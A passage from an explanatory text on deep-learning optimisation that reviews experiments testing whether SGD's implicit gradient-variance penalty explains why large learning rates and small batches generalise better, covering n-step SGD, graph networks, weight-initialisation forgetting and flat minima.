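where c takes the place that η has in the implicit penalty (so μ = c/4). The network was a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, trained for 6,400 epochs with batches of 32, a constant learning rate and no momentum. They also left out batch normalisation, a common technique that makes each example's output depend on the rest of its batch, to keep the experiment close to the theory. For each setting they averaged the best five of seven runs, taking the highest test accuracy in each.

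With the learning rate held at 2⁻⁹, test accuracy rose with c until c = 2⁻⁶ and then fell. The best learning rate without the explicit penalty was also 2⁻⁶. Large c and large η also led to similar training accuracies and final training losses, which suggests that the penalty may help explain why the training loss stops falling at large learning rates.

They then fixed c at 2⁻⁶ and varied the learning rate. Without the penalty, the learning rate with the best test accuracy had been sixteen times the one with the best training accuracy. With the penalty, both were 2⁻⁸. This is what we would expect if a large learning rate helps by supplying the penalty, because it should then be less useful once the loss already contains the penalty.

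If the variance penalty is responsible, the effect of c should depend on c/B, where B is the batch size. Smith and colleagues also tested this, training for 10 million steps at a learning rate of 2⁻⁹ with different batch sizes. They found similar test accuracies when c/B was the same. The rule should fail for very large batches, but those would have taken too much computation to test.

### Why the match is less exact than it looks

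The theory does not justify a match as exact as the one at η = 2⁻⁶. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an epoch has about 1,560 batches. The sum of the learning rates over an epoch, mη, is about 3 at η = 2⁻⁹ and 24 at η = 2⁻⁶. The theorem for shuffled SGD requires mη to be small. According to Beneventano's calculation, when mη is larger, curvature weakens the implicit penalty in steep directions, while the explicit penalty keeps its full strength there.

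The match is looser on Smith and colleagues' second dataset, Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. They trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 4,096 units for 400 epochs with batches of 16. The best learning rate was 2⁻⁵, but the best c was 2⁻², eight times as large. But c = 2⁻⁴ was enough to match the best accuracy from tuning the learning rate, and stronger penalties did better. At the best learning rate, mη is about 117.

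The test also has the ambiguity noted earlier for explicit penalties, because adding a penalty lowers the limit on sharpness. On a full-batch quadratic with η = 2⁻⁹, setting c = 2⁻⁶ lowers that limit from 1,024 to about 304, and raising the learning rate to 2⁻⁶ instead lowers it to 128. Minibatches alter the exact limits, but adding the penalty or raising the learning rate could help by keeping training out of sharp regions.

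An explicit penalty can improve generalisation even if the implicit one isn't what makes large learning rates help. Two regularisers can prevent the same kind of overfitting in different ways, in which case using one makes the other less necessary. Smith and colleagues conclude that their analysis can explain most of the benefit for Wide-ResNets on CIFAR-10. Their experiments are consistent with that conclusion, but also with the penalty playing a smaller role.

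### Taking several steps on each batch

Smith and colleagues invented n-step SGD to weaken the implicit penalty. It takes n steps in a row on the same batch, each with a "bare" learning rate α, before moving to the next batch. The effective learning rate is η = nα.

Counting pairs of steps shows how this affects the penalty. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of steps on batch k, and each adds α²Hₖgₖ to the final position. Their total is

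½(1 − 1/n)η²Hₖgₖ.

Gradient flow on that batch would contribute ½η²Hₖgₖ. A single step misses all of this, but n smaller steps miss only one part in n. The modified loss for shuffled data is therefore

L + (η/4mn) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ‖² = L + (α/4m) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ‖².

At a fixed effective learning rate, sixteen steps per batch cut the penalty to a sixteenth of its strength.

The test targeted a rival explanation, in which small batches help because their gradients are noisy. The usual first-order stochastic equation describes SGD as gradient flow plus noise whose strength depends on η/B. Researchers call this ratio the temperature, by analogy with physics. A larger learning rate or a smaller batch raises it, which in this account leads training to better solutions.

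The two accounts make different predictions for n-step SGD, which takes n steps on each batch. At first order in η, these steps are equivalent to one step n times as long, so the temperature is nα/B. Runs with the same nα should therefore do equally well if temperature determines test accuracy, while runs with the same α should do equally well if the penalty determines it.

On CIFAR-10, Smith and colleagues trained another Wide-ResNet for 400 epochs with batches of 32, tuning α separately for each n. The best test accuracy fell from 93.5% for ordinary SGD to 88.8% for n = 16, even though training with n = 16 used sixteen times as many updates. Accuracy also fell with n when they fixed the number of updates instead of epochs, and when they tuned the length of training along with α.

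Larger n also reduced the largest stable α, which complicates the comparison. If that limit fell by less than a factor of sixteen between n = 1 and n = 16, 16-step SGD could reach higher temperatures than ordinary SGD but still did worse, which is evidence against the temperature account. If it fell by more, 16-step SGD could not reach ordinary SGD's highest temperature or penalty, and its lower best accuracy would fit both accounts.

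The result was clearer for the Fashion-MNIST network, where every n reached similar accuracy at its best learning rate, and accuracy depended on α rather than nα. Multiplying the temperature by n while keeping α fixed made little difference to accuracy. These results held for both a fixed number of epochs and a fixed number of updates. For this network, at least, the temperature in the first-order equation does not determine test accuracy.

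### What remains of the noise account

The dependence on α does not show that the gradient penalty is responsible, because other effects also depend on α. On a quadratic batch loss, for example, steps diverge when αλ exceeds 2, regardless of how many SGD takes before changing batches. An explanation based on limits to sharpness would therefore also make α the important number.

Some effects of noise depend on α as well. In the two-parameter model, each step on an example multiplies the imbalance a² − b² by 1 − α²x²r². If the residual r changes little, n steps reduce the imbalance by a fraction of about

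nα²x²r² = η²x²r²/n.

At a fixed effective learning rate, n-step SGD therefore slows the drift towards balanced minima by a factor of n. Label noise can cause this drift, so n-step SGD weakens both the gradient penalty and one effect of minibatch noise.

Other drifts remain, such as the one along the floor of the earlier valley, where half the examples push the parameters one way across the floor and half push them the other way. When batches are independent, the variance of this sideways motion and the drift along the floor both depend on nα to leading order, so temperature is the right quantity in this case.

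So n-step SGD is good evidence against the claim that temperature alone explains generalisation, but it does not show that noise is irrelevant. Smith and colleagues are also cautious about very large steps, and leave open whether the modified loss fully describes the benefit of small batches or whether oscillations near instability contribute in some networks.

### Removing the variance penalty from graph networks

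Wang and colleagues tried to remove the variance penalty when training graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph using information from neighbouring nodes. Training on random pieces of a graph also changes the loss, so to separate this effect from the penalty's, they compared three ways of training on a graph of 2.45 million products. The first used the full graph. The second divided the graph into random pieces but added up their gradients and updated once per epoch, which leaves no variance penalty. The third updated after every piece. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

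| Training method | SGD | SGD with momentum | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 72.04 | 78.89 | 80.08 |
| Random pieces, one update per epoch | 70.94 | 76.84 | 83.01 |
| Random pieces, one update per piece | 77.70 | 82.60 | 83.15 |

For plain SGD, updating after every piece adds 6.8 points. Wang and colleagues attribute this gain to the variance penalty and conclude that strong performance needs both the changed loss and the chain of separate updates.

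The number of updates is a simpler explanation. The setup divides this graph into ten pieces, and plain SGD has a learning rate of 0.03 in every row, so one update per epoch covers a tenth of the training time that ten updates do. Momentum of 0.9 roughly makes up for this by making each step about ten times longer in effect. With momentum and one update per epoch, the random pieces give 76.84%, 0.9 points below plain SGD with ten updates. Momentum also strengthens the full-gradient penalty, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer training either, but it suggests that much of the 6.8 points comes from training for longer. With Adam, the separate updates make almost no difference.

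A fairer test would raise the learning rate for the accumulated updates or train with them for ten times as many epochs. But a tenfold learning rate would make the full-gradient penalty ten times stronger, and the longer training would take ten times as much computation.

Wang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the pieces. Uniformly random pieces had a gradient variance orders of magnitude lower at random initialisation than pieces that followed the graph's structure, and they gave the best test accuracy on all three large graphs. On a Slovak social network, for example, random pieces reached 83.98%, the full graph 83.40% and three structure-based methods between 78.30% and 80.97%. Noisier batches therefore don't always generalise better. This doesn't contradict the idea that penalising variance can help, since the sampling methods also differ in other ways.

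### How fast a network forgets its starting point

Das and colleagues tested a different consequence of larger steps and smaller batches. If an implicit penalty influences training, it should gradually erase the effect of the initial weights. They measured this effect as the gap between the best and worst average test accuracy when they varied the scale of a nine-layer ResNet's initial weights from 0.1 to 2.5 times a standard value.

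They propose that SGD forgets at a rate set by the sum of η² over all updates, divided by B. This follows from the variance penalty, because its strength is proportional to η/B and each update adds η to the time it acts. The table compares this "clock" with the total training time, which is the sum of η, at different starting learning rates. Both are relative to the first row and assume the same number of epochs and the same schedule.

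| Learning rate | Batch size | Total training time | Forgetting clock | Spread in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 128 | 1 | 1 | 26.5 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 8 | 64 | 22.8 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 10 | 100 | 23.8 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 80 | 6,400 | 9.7 |
| 0.1 | 128 | 100 | 10,000 | 8.1 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 800 | 640,000 | 4.5 |

The spread falls almost steadily as the clock increases. But when the number of epochs is fixed, the clock is the square of the training time, so we cannot separate their effects using these six runs.

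In the long runs, with η = 0.001 and batches of 16, training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 raises the total training time to about 133 on the table's scale. That is more than in the fifth row, where the spread was 8.1 points, yet the longer training barely changed the spread. Many small steps therefore do not replace fewer large ones, as one would expect if the effect comes from finite steps. The clock fits this result somewhat better, since it reaches only about 1,070 in that run, but one might still expect some fall in the spread.

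These networks use batch normalisation, and this allows a more exact explanation. Batch normalisation rescales the outputs of a layer to a fixed variance, so multiplying the layer's weights W by a constant leaves the network's output unchanged. This is a symmetry, and the gradient is therefore perpendicular to W. Each step increases the squared length of the weights by exactly

η²‖g‖².

The gradient also gets smaller as the weights grow, with ‖g‖ = G/‖W‖, where G is its length when the weights have length 1. If G stays roughly constant,

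‖W‖⁴ ≈ ‖W₀‖⁴ + 2G² Σ η²,

where W₀ are the initial weights. Training forgets their size once the second term is much larger than the first. If noise dominates the minibatch gradients, G² is proportional to 1/B, and the result is the clock of Das and colleagues.

The same symmetry shows why the size of the initial weights matters. Multiplying W by a constant q divides the gradient by q, so a step with learning rate η changes the direction of the weights only as much as a step with learning rate η/q² would have changed the direction of the original weights. The largest initial weights were 25 times the smallest, so their effective learning rate was 625 times smaller at the start. The poor test accuracy with large initial weights is therefore partly another example of small learning rates generalising badly, and the experiment does not explain why they do.

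Something other than the implicit penalty can also reduce the spread. With η = 0.01, adding an explicit penalty on the size of the weights reduced it to 0.3 points at both batch sizes. Adam also reduced it greatly, to 4.3 points at a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128. Das and colleagues therefore treat forgetting as a property of the whole training recipe, with finite steps as one contributor.

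### Flat minima and test error

Barrett and Dherin argue that the implicit penalty improves test accuracy because it leads training to flatter minima and because flatter minima have lower test error. They cite earlier experiments for the second claim and treat it as known, although it is disputed.

One reason is that sharpness depends on how a network represents a function as well as on the function itself. With batch normalisation, multiplying the weights by 25 divides their Hessian by 625 without changing any prediction, so the larger weights look much flatter by raw sharpness. In the experiments of Das and colleagues, plain SGD at a low learning rate kept large initial weights large, and those runs had the worst test accuracy. The runs also learned different functions, so this does not prove that flatter minima generalise worse, but it shows that raw sharpness can be misleading when weights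 differ in size.

Barrett and Dherin also ran a test that avoids part of this problem. They added random noise to every parameter of a trained MNIST network, in proportion to the parameter's size and up to 300% of it, and measured how much accuracy the network lost. Networks trained with larger learning rates lost less accuracy. Because the noise is relative, making one layer larger and another smaller by the same factor does not affect the result. In the two-parameter model, the same relative changes in a and b have the same effect on the product ab at (1, 1) and at (10, 0.1), though the sharpness differs about fiftyfold.

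Flatness measures robustness to changes in the parameters, while test error depends on new inputs. Flatter solutions often have lower test error, but in the diagonal linear networks of Even and colleagues, large full-batch steps led to flatter solutions that predicted worse. When some outputs are noisier than others, lower gradient variance can also mean higher sharpness. A modified loss can therefore predict where training goes without predicting whether the result will generalise well. Smith and colleagues similarly warn that the implicit penalty may not be beneficial in all models and datasets.

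### Language models

All these tests used image classifiers, graph networks or small models. Rudoler and colleagues leave language models to future work. They point out that such models may be trained on several datasets and objectives, with many other regularisers and changes to the optimiser. To isolate one implicit effect, researchers would have to switch components on and off in controlled training runs, because the final weights alone would not be enough.

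When a model reads each text only once in pretraining, its loss on the training text differs little from its loss on new text from the same source, so there is little generalisation gap to explain. The variance penalty also disappears from the average motion relative to the expected loss, as noted for one-pass SGD. A larger learning rate may still lead to a better model, but the explanation that Smith and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, with thousands of passes through the same images, does not directly apply.

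The closest evidence is Cattaneo and Shigida's Llama 3 experiment, in which the effect of Adam's β₂ reversed between small and large batches. But they varied the optimiser's settings and did not add or remove a gradient penalty, so the experiment does not show whether such a penalty improves pretraining.
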